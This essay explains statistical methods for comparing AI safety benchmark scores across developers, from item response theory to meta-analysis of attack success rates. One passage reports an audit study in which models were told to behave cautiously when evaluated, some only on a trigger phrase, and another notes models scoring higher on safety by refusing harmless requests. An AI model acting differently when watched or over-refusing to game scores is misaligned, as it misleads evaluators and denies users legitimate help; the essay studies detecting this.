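Rescaling to 0–100 means subtracting the lowest possible score, dividing by the range of possible scores and multiplying by 100. This is a sensible first step when one test reports percentages and the other uses grades from 1 to 5. In the example it changes nothing, so A has 80 and B has 60. Comparing those numbers assumes that 80% is equally hard to reach on both tests. Some analysts use the lowest and highest observed scores instead of the possible ones, which gives A 100 and B 0. That assumes the best and worst models are equally good in both groups, and adding one new model can change every model's score.

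A ranks first and B ranks third. Comparing ranks requires no assumption about the size of the gaps between scores, but it does require assuming that the two groups of models are equally strong. The worst of three excellent models may well be better than the best of three poor ones.

A standard score is a model's distance from its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Both groups here have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. Comparing these scores assumes the two groups have the same average and spread in whatever the tests measure.

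All three methods put A ahead of B, which is wrong if test 2 is hard enough. Ranks and standard scores are safest when the same models took both tests, but then readers can compare A and B directly on either test.

### The item response model

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of the questions together with the level of the test-takers. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a language model passes an item:

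P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the probability of passing the item, which in a refusal test means replying safely.
- θ (theta) is the model's level on whatever the test measures. Psychologists call it "ability", though in a refusal test it is more of a tendency.
- b is the item's difficulty. A model with θ = b passes half the time.
- a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises as θ passes b.

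Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can still give the same model different scores if they differ in discrimination. In *Methodology*, the research organization Epoch AI estimates that the capability benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, at 145.4 on its scale. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML but 72% on ARC-AGI, because scores rise more steeply with capability on ARC-AGI.

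Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P)) / a

Now suppose that every item in test 1 has a difficulty of −0.5, every item in test 2 has a difficulty of 1.0, and a = 1 throughout. Then

A: θ = −0.5 + ln(0.8 / 0.2) = −0.5 + 1.39 = 0.89

B: θ = 1.0 + ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 1.0 + 0.41 = 1.41

so B ranks higher. In fact, all three models that took test 2 rank above A, although B was the worst of them.

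With 100 requests per test, the gap of 0.52 between A and B is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the ranking could still be due to chance. With 400 requests, the gap is about 3.2 times its standard error, if we treat the difficulties as known.

### Why the tests need a link

The difficulties in the example were made up. A real analyst has to estimate them and can't use the six scores in the table to do it.

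The formula depends only on the difference between θ and b. If the analyst lowers the difficulty of test 2 by 1, and also lowers the abilities of the three models that took it by 1, the formula predicts the same scores. Test 2 now has a difficulty of 0, and B drops to 0.41, below A at 1.39. B ranks higher only if test 2 is harder than test 1 by more than 0.98 (1.39 − 0.41), but the published scores fit any difference in difficulty equally well. Longer tests, or more models per company, wouldn't change that.

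The analyst needs something that the two tests share. Suppose a third model, C, took both tests and scored 70% on test 1 and 34% on test 2. C is equally safe both times, so the difference must come from the tests:

ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.34 / 0.66) = 0.85 + 0.66 = 1.51

Test 2 is harder by about 1.5, which is enough to put B ahead. Shared requests would also work, since a request is equally difficult in either test. If the two tests also differ in discrimination, the analyst needs at least two shared models.

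A link based on a single shared model is fragile. If C's developer had trained it on requests like those in test 2 and it had scored 50% there instead of 34%, test 2 would seem harder by only 0.85, and A would come out ahead. Several links are better because the analyst can check whether they agree. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, had to link older benchmarks to newer ones because no benchmark covers every model. It first fits ten "anchor" benchmarks that span both periods, then adds the others while holding the anchors fixed. Its audit tests the anchors first because the scale depends on them.

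A private safety test that a developer runs only on its own models has no link to anyone else's test. The developer could create a link by also running the test on a few open-weight models that other companies test.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the two-parameter model to safety on a large scale. They sent the prompts of eight public benchmarks to up to 192 language models and recorded whether each reply was the kind the benchmark rewards. After they removed unusable items, including those on which every model got the same result, 5,067 items remained.

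They estimated each model's level on each benchmark separately and then looked for patterns across the eight levels. A single common factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
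| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful. Its scores have correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where models score higher for refusing harmful requests. A model can therefore raise its average on a set of tests that mostly measure refusal of harmful requests by refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

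The third factor is the least certain. Some of the statistical criteria favour two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score replies by searching for particular strings of text, so they may group together partly because of how they are scored.

The fitted models also made it possible to shorten the tests. An item gives the most information about an AI model that has an even chance of passing it, so an adaptive test keeps choosing items near its current estimate of the AI model's level. About ten such items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 97–99% fewer than in the full tests. The error was 18–34% smaller than with ten randomly chosen items. But with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

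Another use is auditing. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total looks normal. To test this check, the team told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every prompt in some runs, and only to the model's weakest category or to prompts with a trigger phrase in others. At a threshold that also flags 10% of normal models, the check flagged 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger, but only 35% of those in which the model was cautious throughout. Comparing a model with its own earlier level flagged 84% of the runs with caution throughout. Using both checks presumably also produces more false alarms. All of these models were following an instruction, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to detect.

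The team also identified 13 of 14 distinct models from their answers to 500 selected items. One online model's answers to 33.6% of TruthfulQA items differed from those it gave two months earlier, although repeating the test should have changed only about 2%. Such a check can reveal that the behaviour of a model offered under the same name has changed, but it can't prove which model a company is serving.

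None of this is possible with model cards alone. The study needed a pass or fail for each model on each item, with well over a hundred models from many developers tested on the same items. Model cards usually give one percentage per test, often on private prompts and only for the developer's own models. Even 192 models were barely enough. When the study split the models into halves and fitted the AdvBench results without any stabilizing assumptions, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other, compared with 68% when it used those assumptions.

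Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that benchmark developers should routinely publish such data, and they have built an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 items. One objection is that models could then be trained on the test questions. Publishing questions on dangerous topics could also help people do harm. But fitting an item response model requires only a record of which items each model passed or failed, so a developer could number the items and publish the results without the questions.

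### Linking capability scores

Researchers can also link tests when they have only overall scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the same equation but treated each benchmark as a single item, with one difficulty and one slope. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. This worked because the benchmarks had models in common. The team left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

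Epoch AI maintains this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and its *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the current version to estimate uncertainty better. This version requires each AI model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The highest score so far is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *Messier* (2026) ranked AI models in a similar order by fitting a simpler statistical model, with equal discrimination for all items, to existing results on individual tasks.

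The index has some weaknesses that a safety scale would share. Developers may publish only their flattering scores, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. A score of 100% would also imply an infinite θ, so Epoch AI counts it as 99.9%. On the item response curve with a = 1, this puts θ 6.9 above the benchmark's difficulty, whereas counting 100% as 99% would put it only 4.6 above. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index. The problem would be worse for refusal tests, because their scores are often near the maximum.

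A single number also hides differences between domains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Still, one number is a reasonable summary of capability, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks.

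### Do safety tests measure the same thing?

The correlations are much weaker for safety. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models, dropped eight that hardly separated the models or had formatting problems, and analysed the other 48. They applied two old ideas from psychology. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing should rank the models alike, and discriminant validity means that tests of different things should agree less.

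Benchmarks for the same capability ranked the models alike, but so did benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. Benchmarks with the same safety label often disagreed, and many of the correlations between them were close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. Desai and colleagues say that "bias" may cover several different things, so the disagreement doesn't show that the benchmarks are bad. But it does mean that a shared label is not enough reason to put two tests on one scale.

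Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers scored by exact matching, and free answers judged by a language model. A shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept. For example, one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal tests with free answers.

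They also found that scores on BBQ-accuracy, a bias benchmark, correlate more with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a "bias" column in a dataset of model cards could largely measure reasoning.

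Safety tests of agents rank models even less consistently. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks on twelve models and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the models' average ranks are all the same. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of roughly −0.2 between pairs of rankings, so at least some pairs were negatively correlated.

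Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether they break rules to meet a target. But it was the safest on AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in the material they read.

These results are weaker evidence than the W of 0.10 suggests, because one of the four benchmarks barely separated the models. InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection, gave ten of the eleven models an attack success rate of 0% and the eleventh 2%. Scores this close to the limit of a test are also a problem for a common scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both had a 0% attack success rate on InjecAgent and 100% on AgentDojo. If one company published only its InjecAgent result and the other only its AgentDojo result, their models would look completely different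 on prompt injection. Such scores can't be linked statistically either, because a score at the bottom or top of a scale only shows that the model is somewhere beyond the range of the test.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with up to 22 models. It also found that agent-safety benchmarks rank models differently, and it showed how easily a small sample can mislead. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Across seven models, one R-Judge score had a correlation of −0.64 with AgentHarm scores, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. A model-card dataset covering seven or eight companies is about as small, so its correlations could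 mislead in the same way.

Whether a safety score reflects capability seems to depend on the metric. On R-Judge, models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with their scores on the knowledge test MMLU, but the share of safe records they correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. R-Judge's headline score, F1, is a worse measure than either because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, and five of the 21 models scored lower than that. Desai and colleagues found that bias, ethics and privacy benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, and that privacy correlates negatively with capability. A common scale built from such tests might mostly measure capability, sometimes with the direction reversed.

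### Where a narrower scale is defensible

Together, these studies rule out a single safety scale, at least with current tests. A scale for one narrow behaviour may still be possible.

Compliance with openly harmful requests is the most promising candidate for a common scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test after adjusting for the models' knowledge, although with 19 models the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Refusal benchmarks agreed only weakly in the 56-benchmark study, possibly because it covered a wider range of tests and formats. A scale for harmful compliance should therefore use only tests with similar scoring, and the analyst should check that they agree before combining them.

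Over-refusal needs its own column. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard form a coherent scale if OR-Bench-Hard's scores are reversed, which raises the average correlation between the three from −0.18 to 0.78. But a model then scores higher for refusing harmless requests, so the scale is a good measure of strictness, and the model at the top is not necessarily the safest.

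A common scale may have to be narrow, even within prompt injection. The models' rankings were very similar across the four AgentDojo settings that most models completed (banking, Slack, travel and an office workspace), with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. This supports a scale for AgentDojo-style attacks across different kinds of work, but not one that also includes InjecAgent.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are easier to link than tests of safe behaviour because they can be linked like other capability tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* includes a Cyber ECI, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the general set because that set contained almost none. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it to estimate how far GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, trails closed models. The Cyber ECI is a good example of how to link tests of one risk, but it has two limitations.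 Epoch AI warns that it scales its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether cyber skills are improving faster than others. The Cyber ECI also doesn't measure whether a model's safeguards would stop someone from using its cyber skills.

### Human baselines as a reference point

When two tests share no models or items, human scores can link them. If virology experts score 50% on one company's test and 25% on another's, the second test is probably harder, and an analyst could estimate the difference in difficulty just as with model C. Even without an item response model, readers learn more from "above the median expert" than from "61%".

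Comparing models against expert baselines works only if the experts are equally good, and each company recruits its own. One panel may consist of professors working on their own speciality, and another of graduate students with a time limit and no internet. A dataset should therefore record who the experts were, how many took part, how much time they had, what tools they could use and what they were paid. Some cards also omit the baseline, as Google's did for its virology test.

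A second approach measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute does this for cybersecurity by estimating the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). In principle, a two-hour task means the same in any test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts this with Epoch AI's index, which can combine many more benchmarks because it isn't tied to human time, but has units that are harder to interpret. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to about a doubling of the task length that models could complete. That relationship may no longer hold for a model 24 points above GPT-5.

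Human time is an imperfect scale because two tasks that each take an expert two hours can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, if one requires patience and the other a rare insight. The estimate of how long a task a model can finish also depends on elicitation. The institute's figures assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and a higher limit might well let the same model finish longer tasks.

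Some tests compare the model's work with a human's. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for research in computer science, records how far each AI agent's solution beats or falls short of a human reference solution, and fits an item response model to those margins. This puts tasks with different units on one scale, but the results depend on how good each reference solution is.

Human baselines hardly help in comparing tests of refusals and alignment. Nearly everyone could refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, so the human score would be close to 100% on easy and hard tests alike. For jailbreaks, it is more useful to measure the human attacker's effort. For example, the number of hours a skilled person needed to break a model would be comparable across companies if the attackers had similar skill and access.

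### Company risk thresholds as a reference point

Developers' own risk levels are attractive because they refer to harm rather than test scores. OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's CB-1 are both meant to show that a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. An analyst could record whether each model is below, at or above such a level, regardless of which tests the company ran.

However, each company defines its own thresholds and decides for itself when a model meets them. "High" at OpenAI and CB-1 at Anthropic may describe similar dangers, but no shared test shows that they begin at the same point. Companies also weigh many results together when making these decisions, and the cards that Reed and colleagues studied don't state which results would have changed the outcome. An outsider therefore usually can't convert a threshold into a score on a particular test.

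Thresholds are coarse, too. OpenAI rates all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, so the rating doesn't show which is the most capable. Thresholds may also change over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk are inherently difficult to set, because new vulnerabilities keep appearing and old ones get patched. A skill that is dangerous this year may be part of routine defence later, so a model could drop below a threshold without losing any ability.

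A dataset can still use these levels if it treats them as categories. The coder records the company's level, the date and the wording of the definition, then answers a narrower question, the same for every company, such as "does the developer judge that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon?" The answer can be yes, no, can't rule it out, or not stated. Two companies coded "yes" have made the same judgement, though one may have needed much stronger evidence.

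## Pooling results when companies and tests differ

Researchers can count companies' risk levels but can't average them. Attack success rates are numbers, so averaging them seems more natural. The standard way to do this across separate studies is meta-analysis, which calculates a weighted average and estimates how much the results differ beyond chance. Most of the methods come from medicine. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, written for the handbook of Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They title their first section "Do not start here!" because they want reviewers to choose their question, and decide which studies can answer it, before calculating anything.

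### Whose average?

Suppose five developers each report how often attackers got a forbidden answer from their latest model. The rates are 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20%, and all five used the same public set of attacks under conditions that look similar. The average depends on what the researcher is averaging over:

| Average over | Further assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | None | 10% |
| Released models | The developer at 20% has four such models on the market, and the others have one each | about 14% |
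| Users | The developer at 2% has 60% of all users, and the others have 10% each | 6% |

A regulator comparing companies' practices probably wants the first figure. Someone estimating the public's exposure needs the third, which requires market shares and rates measured with production safeguards switched on.

Meta-analysis doesn't automatically estimate any of these. Its basic version gives the most weight to the most precise result, often the one from the longest test. That makes sense when every study measures the same quantity, but here the developers tested five different models, and a model doesn't matter more to the public because its developer ran more attacks on it.

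### Common-effect and random-effects models

The number each study contributes to a pooled result is its effect size. In medicine, the effect size usually compares patients who received a treatment with patients who didn't. A model card often has no such comparison, so its effect size is a single model's rate, which depends on how hard the test was as well as on the model. If a card reports rates for two models on the same prompts, the difference between the rates is a better effect size because much of the test's difficulty cancels out.

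Each effect size also needs a standard error (SE), which measures how much the result would vary by chance if the developer repeated the test with a fresh sample of similar prompts.

The common-effect model assumes that all k studies estimate a single true value θ and differ only by chance:

yᵢ = θ + eᵢ

Each study's weight is wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ², and the estimate is

θ̂ = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, with a standard error of 1/√Σwᵢ

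The random-effects model gives each study its own true value. These values vary around a mean μ with variance τ² (tau squared):

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

The weights become 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²). As τ² increases, the weights become more equal and the pooled result moves towards a simple average over companies.

Heterogeneity is the variation between results beyond what sampling error would produce. Statisticians describe it with three related quantities:

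- Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − θ̂)². If the studies differ only by chance, Q is about k − 1 on average.
- I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if that is negative. It estimates the share of the variation that comes from real differences.
- τ is the standard deviation of the true values, in the same units as the effect size.

A prediction interval is the range in which the true result of a new, comparable case should fall:

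μ̂ ± t × √(τ² + SE(μ̂)²)

The multiplier t comes from the t distribution and is larger when there are fewer studies.

### Five developers on the percentage scale

If each of the five rates has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, the weights are equal and the mean is 10%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 206, so Q = 206/1.5² = 91.6. Chance alone would give a Q of about 4, so I² is (91.6 − 4)/91.6, or 96%. The variance of the five rates is 206/4 = 51.5. Chance accounts for 1.5² = 2.25 of that, which leaves τ² = 49.25 and τ = 7.0 points.

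The common-effect model gives a 95% interval of 8.7 to 11.3% for the mean. This interval is right for the average of these five models but much too narrow for developers in general. The Hartung-Knapp method bases the standard error on how much the results differ, and it gives an interval of about 1 to 19%. With equal standard errors, this is the same as the ordinary t-interval calculated from the five rates alone.

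The prediction interval is wider still. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) proposed calculating it from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. Here that is three, so t is 3.18 and the interval runs from about −15 to 35%. Deeks and colleagues now use k − 1, which gives −11 to 31%. The t distribution allows only roughly for the uncertainty in τ, and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls it an ad hoc modification.

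The percentage scale is unsuitable whichever version the analyst uses. The calculation assumes a symmetrical bell curve, and when the mean is 10% and τ is 7 points, part of that curve falls below zero, which is impossible for an attack success rate.

### The same data as log-odds

The log-odds of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. The standard error of the log-odds is roughly the standard error of p divided by p(1 − p), with percentages written as fractions. For the developer at 2%, that is 0.015/(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.77.

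| Rate | Log-odds | Standard error | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 | 0.77 | 1% | 12% |
| 5% | −2.94 | 0.32 | 5% | 20% |
| 9% | −2.31 | 0.18 | 14% | 22% |
| 14% | −1.82 | 0.12 | 29% | 23% |
| 20% | −1.39 | 0.09 | 52% | 23% |

Q is now 46.8 and I² is 91%. Restricted maximum likelihood, the default method in Cochrane's software, gives a τ of 0.76. Converted back to percentages, the random-effects mean is 9%. Its Hartung-Knapp interval is 3 to 23%, and the prediction interval with three degrees of freedom is 0.6 to 61%.

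The 9% is the rate for a typical developer, and half of comparable developers have higher rates. The average rate is about 11%, because rates can be much further above 9% than below it. A τ of 0.76 means a developer one standard deviation above the typical one has about twice the odds of a successful attack (e^0.76 = 2.1).

On the log-odds scale, the common-effect mean is 15%, well above the 10% on the percentage scale. To have the same standard error of 1.5 points, the developer with a 20% attack success rate must have run about 711 attacks, with roughly 142 successes, and the developer with a 2% rate about 87, with roughly two. A low rate based on two successes is very imprecise on the log-odds scale, so the two developers with the highest rates get 81% of the weight.

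The prediction interval shows that these five results are a poor guide to a sixth developer's result. Its upper end of 61% doesn't mean that a developer with a result that high exists. If the estimated mean and τ were exactly right, the range would be 2 to 31%, so most of the extra width comes from having only five results. Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird's simpler 1986 method estimates τ at 0.56 instead of 0.76, which lowers the upper end to 48%. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are about five or more studies, so this example only just qualifies. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* recommends caution even when the intervals are, on average, right about as often as they should be.

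Heterogeneity (τ) is also hard to estimate from so few results. On the percentage scale, a 95% interval for τ runs from 4 to 21 points. *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* (Ioannidis, Patsopoulos and Evangelou, 2007) found that published meta-analyses rarely report this uncertainty.

I² can't replace τ because it depends on how long the tests were. When every test has the same standard error, I² = τ²/(τ² + SE²). Much shorter tests, with a standard error of 7 points, would lower I² from 96% to 50%, even if τ were still 7 points and the models differed just as much.

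The mean can't replace τ either. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real medical trials that showed no heterogeneity with 80 invented trials whose results varied widely, and both sets gave exactly the same mean and standard error.

### Explaining differences with meta-regression

Meta-regression tries to explain heterogeneity by adding characteristics of the studies to the model:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

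For instance, x could be 1 if the attackers had several attempts at each request and 0 if they had one. Suppose only the developers at 14% and 20% allowed several attempts. Their average log-odds is 1.45 higher than the others', so the odds of a successful attack are about four times as high. Retries make attacks easier, so an analyst could easily attribute the difference to them.

Some characteristic will nearly always seem to explain the differences between developers' scores. Eight test conditions have to match before two scores are comparable, and each could serve as a predictor. If a condition randomly splits five developers into groups of two and three, there is a 20% chance that the group of two will have either the two highest or the two lowest scores. With eight independent conditions, the chance that at least one produces such a split is 83%. An irrelevant predictor explains a quarter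 of the variation between five results on average, and four predictors explain all of it.

Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and suggest at least ten for each characteristic. Analyzing eight conditions would therefore require at least 80 studies, but the Free Systems collection has 28 cards from nine companies. They also recommend choosing the characteristics before looking at the results, because an explanation found afterwards is at best a hypothesis.

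If each company always uses its own harness, a regression can't separate the harness's effect from the company's, however many models the companies release. Running one model on two harnesses, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra, gives much better evidence of the harness's effect on that model than a regression across companies.

### Several results from one company

The usual pooling formulas assume that results are independent, but results in model cards are not, because models in the same family share training data and methods, and tests in one card often share a grader. Treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

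Suppose five companies each report four models, and the results of any two models from the same company have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the mean is then larger than for 20 independent results by a factor of

1 + (4 − 1) × 0.8 = 3.4

so the 20 results carry about as much information as six independent ones (20/3.4 = 5.9).

A multilevel model handles this by splitting the variation into parts. For test t on model m from company c,

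y = μ + company(c) + model(m) + test(t) + chance

and each part has its own variance. The analyst can then see whether attack rates differ mostly between companies or between one company's models. If several companies use the same test, the model should treat it as the same test in every card. Any correlation in the chance errors, such as when several models answer the same prompts, needs a separate adjustment.

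Even a multilevel model has to estimate the variation between companies from only five companies. It also can't remove a bias that affects every result in a card, such as bias from a lenient grader. For a small dataset, it may be simpler to use one result per company, chosen by a rule the analyst sets in advance, such as "the most capable model available on 1 December".

### Comparing models through a network

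Network meta-analysis can compare options that no study has compared directly. *Undertaking network meta-analyses* (Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses dietary advice as an example. If some trials compare dietitians with doctors and others compare dietitians with nurses, combining them gives an indirect comparison of doctors with nurses.

For model cards, a shared model would again provide the link. Suppose one card tests model A and an open-weight model C on the same attacks, and another card tests B and C on different attacks. In log-odds, A scores 1.0 lower than C (standard error 0.3) and B scores 0.4 lower than C (standard error 0.4). Then

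A − B = −1.0 − (−0.4) = −0.6

SE = √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

The odds of an attack succeeding therefore appear to be 0.55 times as high for A as for B, but the 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 1.46. The indirect comparison is less precise than either of the comparisons it is based on because its variance is the sum of theirs.

The two tests don't have to be equally difficult, since the method uses only differences within each test. But A's advantage over C has to be about the same on both sets of attacks, an assumption known as transitivity. As with linked tests, training C on one set of attacks would violate this assumption. If someone also tests A against B directly, the analyst can check whether the direct and indirect estimates agree.

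Chaimani and colleagues point out that the reasons for leaving an option out of a study should be unrelated to how well that option performs. Developers may violate this by comparing their models only with rivals they beat.

Direct evidence isn't obviously more reliable than indirect evidence in model cards, where a direct comparison may come from a developer that runs a rival's model on its own harness. *Twenty years of network meta-analysis* (Ades, 2024) reports that people commonly say direct evidence is more reliable.

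The main difficulty is a lack of tests shared across companies, because developers run private tests, such as OpenAI's gore test, only on their own models. Third-party evaluators that test several companies' models can supply shared comparisons. Averaging model A's scores from some cards and model B's from others, then subtracting one average from the other, isn't a network meta-analysis, because it mixes differences between the tests with differences between the models.

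### Funnel plots and hidden results

A funnel plot shows each study's effect size against its standard error. Results from small studies should spread widely on both sides of the mean, and those from large studies lie close to it. If small studies are missing from one side, researchers may have left unwelcome results unpublished. But Sterne, Sutton and colleagues warn in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* against treating an uneven plot as proof of publication bias, because it can have several other causes.

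One of these causes almost always affects attack success rates. In the log-odds table above, the standard error falls steadily from 0.77 to 0.09 as the rate rises from 2% to 20%. A funnel plot of these results would look lopsided, as if someone had hidden small tests with high attack rates, although the example contains no hidden results. The pattern would remain even if all five developers ran 400 attacks each, because the standard error would still fall from 0.36 at 2% to 0.13 at 20%.

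There are also too few companies for a funnel plot. *Diet and ADHD, Reviewing the Evidence* omitted funnel plots because at least ten studies are recommended. Statistical tests for asymmetry have low power in small samples.

Funnel plots are also poorly suited to how developers probably select results. They work best when the missing studies are small, but a large developer can run a test on thousands of prompts and still leave the result out of the card. The reason codes for empty cells are a better guide to such omissions. *ROB-ME*, by Page, Sterne and colleagues, presents a tool for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence in a meta-analysis that could be adapted to model cards.

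### Recovering standard errors

Without a standard error, an analyst can't weight a result by its precision. Sometimes the card contains enough information to calculate one:

| What the card reports | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|
| Rate p and number of independent items n | SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) |
| Rate and a 95% confidence interval | Divide the width of the interval by 3.92, after converting to log-odds if it is lopsided |
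| Rate, number of prompts and attempts per prompt | Calculate a lowest and a highest plausible value |
| Rate only | Try several item counts and see whether the conclusion changes |

The third row needs care because attempts on the same prompt aren't independent. Suppose a developer makes ten attempts on each of 50 prompts and reports a 10% success rate. Treating these as 500 independent attempts gives a standard error of 1.3 points. If all ten attempts on a prompt always have the same outcome, there are only 50 independent observations and the standard error is 4.2 points. The true standard error is somewhere between these two values.

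The number of runs also matters. An average of ten runs is more stable than a single run, while the best of ten is a maximum rather than an average. If the card doesn't specify which of these it reports, the item count isn't enough to determine how stable the score is.

Scores of 0% and 100% cause a different problem. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the first formula gives a standard error of zero and thus infinite weight, and the log-odds is undefined. Analysts often add half a success and half a failure, but a model fitted directly to the counts is usually better.

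Missing standard errors may have little effect on the mean when developers differ greatly. With τ at 7 points, doubling one developer's standard error from 1.5 to 3 reduces its weight by only about 12%. An unweighted average would therefore be almost as good. But without standard errors, nobody can tell how much of the spread between developers is due to chance.

### The case for pooling, and the reply

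Meta-analysis has had critics since its early days. In 1978, the psychologist Hans Eysenck called one meta-analysis "an exercise in mega-silliness" (Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues, *Introduction to Meta-Analysis*, 2009). A common complaint is that the method mixes apples and oranges by combining studies that differ too much. Deeks and colleagues reply that combining different studies is fine if the question is broad enough to cover them all. For example, they say a reviewer may reasonably pool trials of different drugs to estimate the average effect of the whole class.

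The better argument for pooling is that differences between studies are just as much a problem for the alternatives. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024) notes that studies too diverse for a meta-analysis are also too diverse to combine in other ways. Reviewers who refuse to pool often write "most companies improved" instead, which also combines the results, but by unstated rules. A random-effects analysis at least measures how much the results disagree. The prediction interval of 0.6 to 61% shows why an industry average should be quoted with caution.

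However, people tend to remember the mean and forget the interval. The random-effects mean is correct only if the studies' biases roughly cancel out, which Deeks and colleagues consider unlikely even in medicine. This is even less likely for model cards if most developers choose test conditions that make their models look safe. The average would then be too low, and adding more companies wouldn't correct it.

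Pooling is worthwhile when developers used the same test under similar conditions, or when each card compares two models on the same prompts and the analyst pools the differences. Even then, the analyst should report the prediction interval before the mean.

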